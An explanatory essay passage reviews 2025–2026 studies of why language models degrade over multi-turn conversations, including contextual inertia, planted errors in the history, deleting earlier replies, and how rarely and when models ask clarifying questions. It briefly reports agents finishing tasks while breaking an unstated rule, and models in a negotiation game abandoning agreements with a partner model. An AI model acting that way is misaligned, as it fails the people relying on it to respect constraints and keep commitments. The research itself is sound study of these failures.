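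P(11th) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d)ⁿ)

If d is 0.5, four mentions raise the probability from 60 to 96 percent. If the user is skimming and d is only 0.1, four mentions raise it only to 70 percent. If the replies give departure times and prices but no date, d is zero and the user's silence is not evidence. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that a model should become more confident only to the extent that the user had a real chance to object.

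Models can become surer without any such reason. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested changes of mind.) A user wants to know what John's physical therapy cost and supplies the facts one at a time: six weeks, twice a week, two hours per session. Before the user gives a price, the model remarks that if insurance covers 80 percent, John pays only 20 percent, although the user has not mentioned insurance. When the user gives the price, $125 an hour, the model treats the 80 percent coverage as fact and answers that John pays $600. The right answer is $3,000.

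### Four causes proposed from the logs

Laban and colleagues examined the logs of their sharded conversations and proposed four reasons for the decline: the models answer too early, rely on their earlier attempts, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies that add assumptions.

Models often answer before they have the facts. The average score was 30.9 when a model first tried to answer in the first fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the second case. These figures cover only Python functions and maths, because on the other four tasks the models nearly always tried to answer at once. Laban and colleagues think that models fill the gaps in an early answer with guesses, which then conflict with what the user says later. This is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. The simulation stopped at the first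 correct answer, so if the researchers measured a conversation's length by only the turns that took place, any correct first attempt would fall near the end.

Later attempts also get longer. By the end of a sharded conversation, answers were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the full instruction. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat and attribute it to old assumptions that the model fails to drop. Their best evidence is that even correct answers were longer. Correct Python functions averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 with the full instruction, and correct database queries were 14 percent longer in sharded conversations. Since both versions worked, the extra code was presumably left over from earlier attempts.

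The summarising task shows which turns a model draws on, because the user provides new documents each turn and the model has to cite them. In summaries from the eighth turn, 20 percent of citations went to documents from that turn and 13 percent to documents from the first, but only 8 percent each to documents from the second and third. Stronger models showed less of this pattern. Neglecting the middle turns is closer to forgetting than to carrying an error forward, but the two problems can combine. If a user mentions in the third message that they have most of next week to pack, the model is likely to overlook this clue to the right date because it came mid-conversation.

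The comparison for long replies is better controlled than the one for early answers. Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten attempts at the same instruction by reply length. The shortest fifth averaged 40.7 and the longest fifth averaged 35.6. The difference was larger for Python functions, at 55.3 against 42.5. For tool calls, however, the shortest replies scored worst. Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model then confuses with the user's requirements. Another possible explanation is that models write more when a conversation is already going badly.

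The four causes fit together well. A model that writes a long, complete answer to an incomplete request has to make up details, and it then revises that answer instead of starting over. But Laban and colleagues found these patterns in conversations that had already taken place, so perhaps some problems make models answer early, write at length and fail.

### Contextual inertia

Chen and colleagues focused on the reliance on earlier attempts, which they call contextual inertia. A model shows this inertia when it keeps to its earlier reasoning after new instructions arrive, even if part of that reasoning no longer holds. They studied two kinds of conversation. In one, the user supplied the facts of a problem piece by piece. In the other, the user started with a complete problem that contained wrong values, then corrected them one at a time.

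As a measure of inertia, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how similar the model's last reply was to the one before it in logic and sequence of steps. A 1 meant a completely new approach, a 4 meant the same steps with only small changes, such as different numbers, and a 5 meant a near copy. Most pairs of replies scored 4 or 5.

If the previous reply set the problem up correctly, the best next reply may be very similar, changing one number and keeping the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore split the conversations by whether the last answer was right. A model that checked its earlier work should build closely on good replies and depart from bad ones. But the similarity ratings had almost the same distribution in both groups, including when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rating. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model carries on with its previous reasoning whether or not it was sound.

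There is a small problem with the way they split the conversations. A sound conversation that ends in a slip of arithmetic counts as a bad one, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. How much this matters depends on how many failures begin in the last turn, and Chen and colleagues estimated that as well. They gave GPT-4o conversations with wrong final answers and asked it to choose among three causes:

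- Earlier replies were acceptable in themselves but misleading once new information arrived.
- Earlier replies were wrong, and the model passed the error on.
- Earlier replies were generally good, and the model went wrong in the last turn.

Between 70 and 90 percent of the failures fit one of the first two descriptions. The share was still over 70 percent for o3 and GPT-5-mini, two stronger models that Chen and colleagues tested later.

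This is the most direct estimate of how often errors come from earlier replies, but it has two important limits. First, a language model made the judgement after the fact, and Gemini's second opinion covered only the similarity ratings. Second, when an earlier reply contains a mistake and the last reply is wrong, the judge may blame the earlier mistake even though the model might have failed without it.

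The other limit is that Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved more than 70 percent of the time when it had all the information in one message. They wanted to exclude problems that were too hard for the model, which makes sense for studying the effect of conversation, but this also removes many of the cases in which the model would have failed in the last turn whatever came before. The figure therefore applies to failures on problems the model can usually solve, and the share among all wrong answers in long conversations is probably lower.

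### Planting mistakes in the history

Deliberately planting errors is a better way to test whether earlier errors cause later ones. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in which the user poses a problem, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and the user poses the same problem again. In other versions, the user suggested the wrong answer. Even GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38 percent of their performance on maths (43 problems about shapes) and 40 percent on coding.

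The maths result is odd because the planted answers could be very poor. On problems that a model always solved by itself, the planted answer was a random whole number between 0 and 100, with no reasoning. The user hadn't accepted it either, and someone who is asked the same question twice would normally suspect that their first answer was wrong. So the formula for the user's silence can't explain this result, and the earlier answer must itself influence the model.

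In tests with small open models, showing a planted mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14 percent. Four replies that mention 11 December are a milder form of this repetition. Nam and colleagues also found that models given one working solution to a programming problem tended to repeat its approach even when others would have worked. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that inertia follows both good and bad replies.

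The programming conversations described earlier gave little evidence that a model's mistakes lead it to make new ones, rather than just repeat the old ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and checked how well the model did at turn 100.

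Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the errors at turn 100 were new ones. In the simple model above, this means a was greater than zero. Even the largest models they tested got worse as the history filled with errors. Those models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so the length of the conversation was not the problem.

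Sinha and colleagues attribute this to how models learn. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and a text with many mistakes is likely to contain more. The model therefore learns to continue the patterns in a text, including errors it made earlier. The same tendency is useful when a user gives three examples of a format and wants a fourth.

Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two reasons. First, these models have had further training that rewards right answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the text. Second, the models see their earlier answers without the reasoning that produced them, and don't refer to those answers when they reason again. In this task they don't need to, since they can work out the total from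 the user's messages alone.

Reasoning does not always help, though. Both reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in conversation as the other models. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before solving the problem themselves. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 51.9 to 18.8 percent. GPT-5 fell only from 87.5 to 81.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2 to 90.4. On some of the other competitions, those two lost nothing. A wrong draft clearly affects the strongest models much less, and the models on sale in December 2026 are newer than the ones tested.

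Cheng and colleagues studied how a draft affects later solutions using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Every attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count how many changes would turn one attempt into another. After a wrong draft, the models' new solutions were closer to the draft than solutions they produced without seeing it, even when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them against copying it. A model can therefore reject an answer and still reuse its structure.

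These drafts came from the prompt, not from the model's own earlier turns, so the experiment only partly matches conversation. It still suggests why a correction may not be enough. A user who writes "No, I meant the 18th" marks one date as wrong, but that date and the plans the model based on it are still in the text.

### Replacing the earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies mislead it, removing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this on finished sharded conversations by keeping all the user's messages, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and having the same model regenerate its last reply. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the mean score rose from .550 to .577. The gain of .027 is small, but its 95 percent confidence interval (.013 to .041) excludes zero.

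The average hides much larger effects in both directions. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (about half) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (about one in seven) into failures. Accuracy on these tasks rose only from 69 to 75 percent because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with.

Whether it helped depended on the task and the model. Scores on tool calls rose by .223, with gains for all five models. Scores on Python functions fell by .133, with losses for four of the five. The effect on database queries was too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 overall, while the other four models gained. The Python scores fell even though the user's messages contained the whole specification by the last turn. The earlier drafts must still have been useful, probably because revising a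 program that mostly works is easier than writing it in one go.

Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gains. One is that "Acknowledged" is short, and shorter conversations may be easier to handle regardless of content. In 264 conversations, they repeated the word until it was as long as the reply it replaced. The gain was .068, compared with .069 for the single word. The lengths were matched only by word count, and models process text in smaller units, so the match was not exact. Even so, the two gains are close enough that length explains little of the improvement.

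The other explanation is luck, since a model that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. To test this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and had it write the last reply again, both with the original history and with the replaced one. The replies written with the replaced history scored .358 higher. This gain is much bigger than .027 because the 40 conversations were selected, and many were failures with room to improve. The result confirms that the model's earlier replies did harm in those conversations, but it covers only one fairly small model.

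### Changing one reply at a time

Replacing all the replies at once can't show which one lowered the model's performance, so Li and colleagues also selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's later messages unchanged, and had the model generate new versions of all its later replies. Then they repeated this with the next reply.

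At least one of these edits improved the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 percent). This count is generous because each conversation got about six edits on average and only one had to help. Of the individual edits, 31.5 percent raised the score, 10.8 percent lowered it and 57.6 percent left it unchanged, so keeping or removing a reply usually made no difference.

Chance again accounts for part of this. In the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, Li and colleagues compared 219 edits with reruns from the same point with the reply unchanged. The edits scored .085 higher on average. Of the 219, 57 did better than the rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. They also repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. So editing a single reply raises the score on average, but not very dependably in a given conversation.

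The position of the harmful reply varied between conversations. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of replacing it (−.005). Edits to earlier replies helped slightly more often, but the relation was weak. In 100 of the 151 conversations that an edit improved, more than one edit worked, so there was often no single turn at which the conversation went wrong.

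Li and colleagues examined what the edits changed inside Qwen3-14B. A model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers, which researchers can compare between two versions of a conversation. Within a single task or conversation, edits that helped tended to change these numbers more than edits that made no difference, but the pattern reversed when the researchers pooled all the data. On the captioning task, restoring the original numbers seemed to undo some of the benefit, but a second set of conversations left this uncertain. How much attention the model gave a reply, meaning how strongly that reply fed into the next word, did not predict whether replacing it would help. These results are compatible with the idea that earlier replies steer later ones, but they don't reveal a common mechanism.

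### Omitting replies from real conversations

Sharded conversations are artificial, and a model's replies may matter more when real people respond to them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' messages with the full history and with several reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

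Shortening each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary worked best. For three of the four models, the answers were about as good as with the full history or better. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, and deleting the user's earlier messages as well lowered it a lot. The history mattered so little partly because 36.4 percent of the later messages made sense by themselves. People change the subject or ask a new question that needs no background.

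The history in this test came from the original chats, so the models were mostly reading replies other models had written. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, omitting them often worked about as well as keeping them. In their tests on the sharded maths problems from Laban and colleagues' benchmark, omitting the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

To find out how often earlier replies cause errors in ordinary use, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. It found them in 104 of 729 turns (about 14 percent) and in 59 of 150 conversations. In one example, a user has code that plots data with a method called UMAP and asks the model to "use t-SNE instead", which is another method. The model keeps a setting meant for UMAP, which causes a bug. When it doesn't see the earlier reply, it writes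 correct code.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or from collections of code. All 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This is not very surprising, since a model can't carry over a setting from a reply that is no longer there, but it does show that long histories alone don't produce these errors. During the test, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It treated the Wikipedia passages as its own because they were in the assistant's place.

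### Would deleting the history solve the problem?

These experiments suggest a simple remedy, which rests on the following argument:

1. Conversations often fail because of what the model wrote earlier.
2. The content of those replies does the harm, and not merely their length.
3. The model doesn't need its earlier replies to answer the next message well.
4. The user's messages contain enough information for the right answer.
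5. Therefore, deleting the model's earlier replies will put the conversation right.

The claim that earlier replies cause failures has good support. Planting mistakes in them lowers accuracy, and replacing them fixed about half of the failed conversations in Li and colleagues' study. The other half still failed, so either the history was not the only problem or removing it caused new ones. The 70 to 90 percent that Chen and colleagues attribute to earlier replies is not an estimate of how many failures deleting those replies would fix.

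The evidence that content matters more than length is even stronger. "Acknowledged" helped equally whether it was one word or hundreds, and the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested handled a hundred turns almost perfectly when the earlier answers were right.

The weak part of the argument is its claim that the model can do without its replies. Models wrote worse Python functions when they couldn't see their earlier drafts, and 195 conversations that had succeeded failed when the replies were removed. Real users also refer to what the assistant has written. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for references and then writes "The second one is not working", which can't be understood without the list. Replies can also help a model keep track of context. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested whether models keep to the same time period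 across a series of questions. Models did worse when they saw their own earlier answers than when they saw correct ones, because their errors carried over into later answers. But when they saw only the questions, they lost track of the period.

Deleting only the harmful replies would avoid these losses if those replies could be identified in advance. Li and colleagues could identify them only by trying each edit and scoring the result, which requires knowing the right answer, and a reply's position is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Huang and colleagues trained a small program to predict when the full history would give a better answer. It kept over 99 percent of the performance of always using the full history while cutting the text to 87 percent of its original length. That saves money, but it doesn't yet identify which replies cause errors.

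The assumption that the user's messages are sufficient is true in a sharded conversation because the researchers put all the facts in those messages. A model that ignores its earlier guesses can therefore start again with everything it needs. But in the train conversation, removing the assistant's four replies would leave only a request for "next Friday" and four further requests that depend on it. The model would have the same two dates to choose from and would most likely choose the 11th again.

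## Whether models check their understanding before going on

When a user says "next Friday", only the user knows whether that means the 11th or the 18th. The assistant can't find out by rereading the conversation, so it has to ask, or at least tell the user its guess.

### What "Got it" is worth

An assistant may instead write "Got it! Let me find you a train for next Friday." An acknowledgement like this is evidence of understanding only if a listener who has lost the thread would be less likely to give it. Its strength depends on a ratio:

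strength = P(this reply, if the assistant has the right date) / P(this reply, if it has the wrong date)

If the assistant writes "Got it" equally often whether or not it has understood, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the reply. For a user who wants the 18th, "Got it, Friday 11 December" brings the ratio down to about zero, because an assistant with the right date would hardly ever write it. The date alone reveals the error, so the assistant could leave out "Got it".

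### Who does the checking in real conversations

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted how often each side of a conversation does this kind of work. They used three sets of conversations in English:

- WildChat, in which people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats
- Bing Chat, from a commercial service with millions of users that also ran on OpenAI's models
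- MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the part of the assistant

They sorted what people and assistants do into eight grounding acts. Some advance the conversation, some prevent misunderstandings, and some address those that have already happened.

| Purpose | Act | In the train conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The assistant lists trains |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I see, next Friday" |
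| Advancing | Follow-up | "Do you need a return ticket too?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Do you mean the 11th or the 18th?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | The assistant lists trains for both Fridays, then hotels, then packing tips |
| Addressing trouble | Repair | "No, I meant the 18th" |
| Addressing trouble | Reformulation | The user makes the same request in other words |
| Addressing trouble | Restart | The user opens a new chat and asks again |

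GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and it did fairly well on a small sample the researchers had labelled by hand (an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect). The researchers had often disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups, and their two best-known results are about those two kinds of question.

In those results, models were three times less likely than the users in the same chats to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Users clarified in 6 percent of their turns and models in 2 percent. But users and assistants have different jobs, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2 percent of their turns. So the threefold difference doesn't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more.

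The result on follow-ups holds up better. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models also produced more acknowledgements than people, such as "I understand", and they over-responded by covering several possibilities at once in 45 percent of their turns, against 5 percent for the human assistants. If Laban and colleagues are right that long replies bring in extra assumptions, covering several possibilities is a poor substitute for asking a question.

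Repairs also made up a larger share of users' turns with the models, at 18 percent compared with 3 percent when a person played the assistant. Reformulations made up 5 percent, compared with 4 percent. The human assistants may have understood more without asking, or had easier requests. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the three sets contain different kinds of task, which makes direct comparison difficult.

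Early misunderstandings also tended to be followed by more. In WildChat, 12 percent of first turns addressed a misunderstanding, but if one turn did so, the chance that the next one did too was 30 percent. In Bing Chat the figures were 8 and 32 percent. Successful moves clustered in the same way, from 32 to 47 percent in WildChat. This fits the idea that errors lead to more errors, but it would also happen if some requests were hard or some users hard to please. A better comparison would be with second turns that followed a trouble-free first turn, but Shaikh and colleagues don't give that number.

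### A benchmark for asking at the right time

If trouble clusters, predicting it early would be useful. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message, without the assistant's reply, whether the user's next message would advance the conversation, disambiguate or address trouble. It scored 0.61, only slightly better than chance, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

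They then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening WildChat messages for which this forecaster had been both confident and correct. For example, a model should ask a clarifying question in response to "I need to remove a heart", but not in response to a request to convert one data type to another in the programming language Rust. A model gets a point for following up when the forecaster predicted that the user would advance, for asking a clarifying question when it predicted that the user would disambiguate or address trouble, and for doing neither when it predicted that the user would do none of these.

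Existing models averaged 23 percent. GPT-4o scored 25.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27.0 and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, 25.3. They were right on 96 percent of the messages that needed no question and on 2 percent of those that did. The four kinds of message were about equally common, so a model that never asked a question would score roughly 25 percent, and these models behaved more or less that way.

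When the forecaster predicted trouble, the researchers added an instruction to ask for clarification, and when it predicted that the user would build on the answer, they added an instruction to follow up. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5 percent, twice the score of the much larger models.

That gain deserves some caution. The "right" response in RIFTS comes from a forecast of what the user would do next, and nobody checked whether a question would have served the user better. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but a short list of common causes would answer it quite well. The intervention also uses a forecaster that works by the same method as the one that selected the test messages, though it was trained on different conversations, so part of the improvement is agreement between two similar forecasters. These problems don't affect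 the finding that the models almost never ask for clarification unless told to.

### How training discouraged questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), an earlier study led by Shaikh, found that models ask few questions partly because of preference training. A chat model usually learns to predict text, then to imitate sample conversations. Preference training comes next, using pairs of replies in which a person or another model preferred one. The researchers put Mistral 7B through the last two stages and also examined a set of Llama 7B models that others had trained on real human preferences. Preference training reduced the number of grounding acts for every starting model and training algorithm tested, so the models more often replied as though they had understood.

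A likely reason is that an answer looks more helpful than a question to somebody who rates one reply at a time. Su and Cardie (2026) take a similar view in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models a thousand questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when asked for an answer, the models nearly always gave one. Even the Claude models, which asked the most, asked a clarifying question in only about 5 percent of their replies to ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

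"Knowing" may be too strong a word, though, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that overuses the label will label most of the truly ambiguous ones correctly. The instructions also asked for a direct answer, which tends to discourage clarifying questions. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

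### What newer models do

Newer models ask more often, but the rate varies widely between models. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave models office tasks with a piece of information missing, and a tool for asking the user about it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 completed only 3 percent of its sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude, but the models differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of asking.

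Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. (This is not the team that omitted replies from real conversations.) They wrote one complete version and six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. They ran every model in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model tools and controls what text it sees. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6 percent with the fourth. The rate varied more by harness than by model, mostly because of the fourth harness. Developers who build a product around a model therefore partly determine how often it asks.

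The study also found that agents' questions helped much less when the missing information was a rule than when it was the goal. When the researchers left out the goal, success fell from 76.5 to 12.5 percent, and they estimated that answering the agents' questions would have recovered 24 percentage points. When they left out a rule about what the agent was allowed to do, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every finished task broke the unstated rule, so none counted as a success. Answering their questions would have recovered an estimated 3 points. It is harsh to mark an agent down for breaking a rule it was never given, but an agent can carry on without noticing that a rule is missing, whereas it has an obvious reason to ask when it has no goal.

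Coding agents may check their understanding more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about a study by Anthropic, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than its users interrupt it. This differs greatly from the 2 percent in the chat logs, though the study doesn't establish whether Claude Code asks at the right moments. None of these tests includes the flagship models of late 2026.

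### When a question is worth its cost

More questions aren't always better. An assistant that asked about every ambiguous word would be unbearable, and people don't behave like that either. Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, R the cost of repairing it later, and q the cost of a question. Then asking pays if

p × R > q

Suppose a late repair takes six turns and a question takes one. With a 20 percent chance of error, going ahead without asking adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 turns on average, so the assistant should ask. With a 10 percent chance, it adds only 0.6 turns, so the assistant should just answer. The two options are equal when the chance of error is one in six, about 17 percent. In the train example, the assistant had a 40 percent chance of being wrong, so it should clearly have asked.

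R depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. If each item takes two turns to redo, the break-even point falls with every booking:

| The user notices the wrong date after | Turns to put it right | Asking at the start pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| the train | 2 | 50% |
| the hotel | 4 | 25% |
| the restaurant | 6 | 17% |
| the museum tickets | 8 | 12.5% |
| the itinerary | 10 | 10% |

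These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. An assistant can reasonably guess what the user means if the user will notice a mistake right away, but it should ask if other work will depend on the guess.

The assistant can also state its assumption and proceed, which adds a few words. If the chance of error is p, and the user notices the date right after the train search with probability d and otherwise only after the restaurant, this takes an average of p × (2d + 6(1 − d)) extra turns. With a 20 percent chance of error and a user who notices right away half the time, the average is 0.8 turns, which is better than asking (1) or guessing without giving the date (1.2). If the user notices right away only one time in ten, the average rises to 1.12, and asking is slightly better. With a 40 percent chance of error, the average is 1.6 even if the user notices right away half the time,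 so the assistant should still ask.

People often seem to act first and check afterward. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations in a Minecraft-like world, where an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" which blocks to place. Builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous expressions such as "the previous one". They placed the block and then asked "like that?". When they did ask first, it was usually because the architect had left out something they needed to know ("what color blocks?"). Sometimes they guessed the next step and asked, for example, whether they were going to repeat the pattern on the other side.

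The language models did almost the reverse. They asked more about ambiguous expressions and less about gaps in the task, and they never placed the blocks first and then checked. The numbers are tiny, however. Of 16 expressions that could refer to more than one thing in the scene, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five and the human builders about none. The models also had instructions requiring them to ask whenever anything was potentially unclear, while the builders did not.

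The builders' habit makes sense because the architect is watching, so d is close to one, and removing a misplaced block takes only a moment, so R is small. It still sometimes went wrong. One builder copied "the same thing" to the other side and then had to revise it extensively, whereas a model in the same situation had asked how to mirror the blocks. A non-refundable hotel booking is much harder to undo than a misplaced block, so an assistant shouldn't simply copy the builders.

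### Putting a value on information

The rule above assumes that the answer will settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory, which also covers questions that help only a little. The assistant assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ the user might want, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be in that case. The value of acting straight away is that of the best available action:

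V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For a possible question, the assistant imagines each answer y, updates its probabilities to b_y, and works out how well it could do then. The value of the information is the average improvement:

VoI = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the turns spent asking, and otherwise it acts. In the train example, picking the 11th has an expected result of −0.4 × 6 = −2.4 turns. After asking "Do you mean the 11th or the 18th?" the expected result is 0, so the question saves 2.4 turns on average and takes one. Asking "Would you like a window seat?" wouldn't help it choose between the dates.

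Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate all these probabilities. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so a good policy should ask more questions before diagnosing. One alternative to their method asked a fixed number of questions, and another asked until the model reported enough confidence. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each case.

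The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In one series of tests with Gemini, it won at the three lowest penalties and lost at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96 points, while never asking would have scored 0. The rule can't do worse on average than acting at once if the probabilities are accurate, since it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. So the model was presumably overestimating how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases, where mistakes matter more, than for animals.

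### Asking too late

A question also loses value while the assistant waits. If it asks about the date only after booking the train and the hotel, the answer can still save the restaurant, but the first two bookings need redoing anyway. Gulati and colleagues express this as a limit:

value of asking at time t ≤ value of asking at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the work so far that depended on the missing information. The experiment measured the effect by starting agents on incomplete tasks and supplying the missing information at a set point, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks with software tools.

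| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Models recovered nearly all of the lost performance if they learned the goal early, but none of it if they learned the goal after the halfway point. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50 percent. If timing had the same effect in those tasks, both models would have asked too late to get most of the benefit. But the office tasks were so hard that models seldom succeeded even with complete instructions, so the timing of their questions made little measurable difference.

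The results from Gulati and colleagues don't support their stronger general claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On software repairs, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. The clearest drop below the baseline, the 0.25 in the table, is based on 28 combinations of task and model. A late question usually wastes some work, but it can still be worth asking.

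### Costs that a count of turns leaves out

Extra questions also tend to be worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, found that success levelled off as models asked more questions, while the share that users could answer fell. Each further question in a row may therefore have a higher cost q and a lower value.

A less obvious drawback is that people check an assistant's answers less after it asks them a question. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a flat or planning a night in New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less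 time going over the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones.

Users were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to fit a smart lock themselves or have somebody do it. The user asks for a fitter, and the assistant recommends one who can't come until after the user's deadline. The user remembers discussing the fitting and assumes it is settled. The study's design doesn't separate the effects of the questions and the more personal recommendations that followed, but the two occur together in ordinary use anyway.

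In the calculation above, asking a question lowers p for the point it settles but also lowers d for everything near it. An assistant that has asked about the date should still write "Friday 18 December" in the hotel offer, because the user is now less likely to look for mistakes.

### Can two models agree on a plan?

Assistants increasingly deal with other assistants on their users' behalf, so they have to check their understanding with another model. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested this with a game in which two models share a limited supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each earns points by completing private projects that need certain mixtures of materials. The models exchange up to five messages each, then buy at the same time without seeing the other's order. If their combined orders exceed the supply, neither gets anything. The researchers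 ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone when given all the information, so failures had to come from the interaction.

When the two models' interests conflicted most, talking raised pairs' earnings from 18 to 63 percent of the best possible joint score. Pairs reached the best joint plan in at least one round in 82 percent of games, so Yao and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that pairs "consistently fail" to reach it. When the goals were compatible, Claude and GPT-5 mini found the best plan together in 91 percent of rounds, compared with 44 percent for two copies of Qwen.

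Nearly 16 percent of rounds ended with the pair ordering too much, often after they seemed to have agreed. A language model that reviewed the transcripts classified 42 percent of those rounds as cases where at least one side had abandoned an agreement. In some cases, one model proposed a split, the other accepted it, and the first then worked out its order without referring to its own proposal. In the train example, this would be like an assistant asking which Friday, writing "Got it, the 18th", and then booking the 11th.

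To test whether missing information was the cause, the researchers showed both models each other's projects from the start, using GPT-5 mini and Qwen. The share of rounds in which one side misjudged the other's situation fell from 37.5 to 1 percent. The shares of abandoned agreements (14.8 to 13.8 percent) and of rounds with the best plan (52.9 to 50 percent) hardly changed. In rounds where a safe but second-best split left room for improvement, the pairs repeated the old split 47 percent of the time, up from 23 percent.

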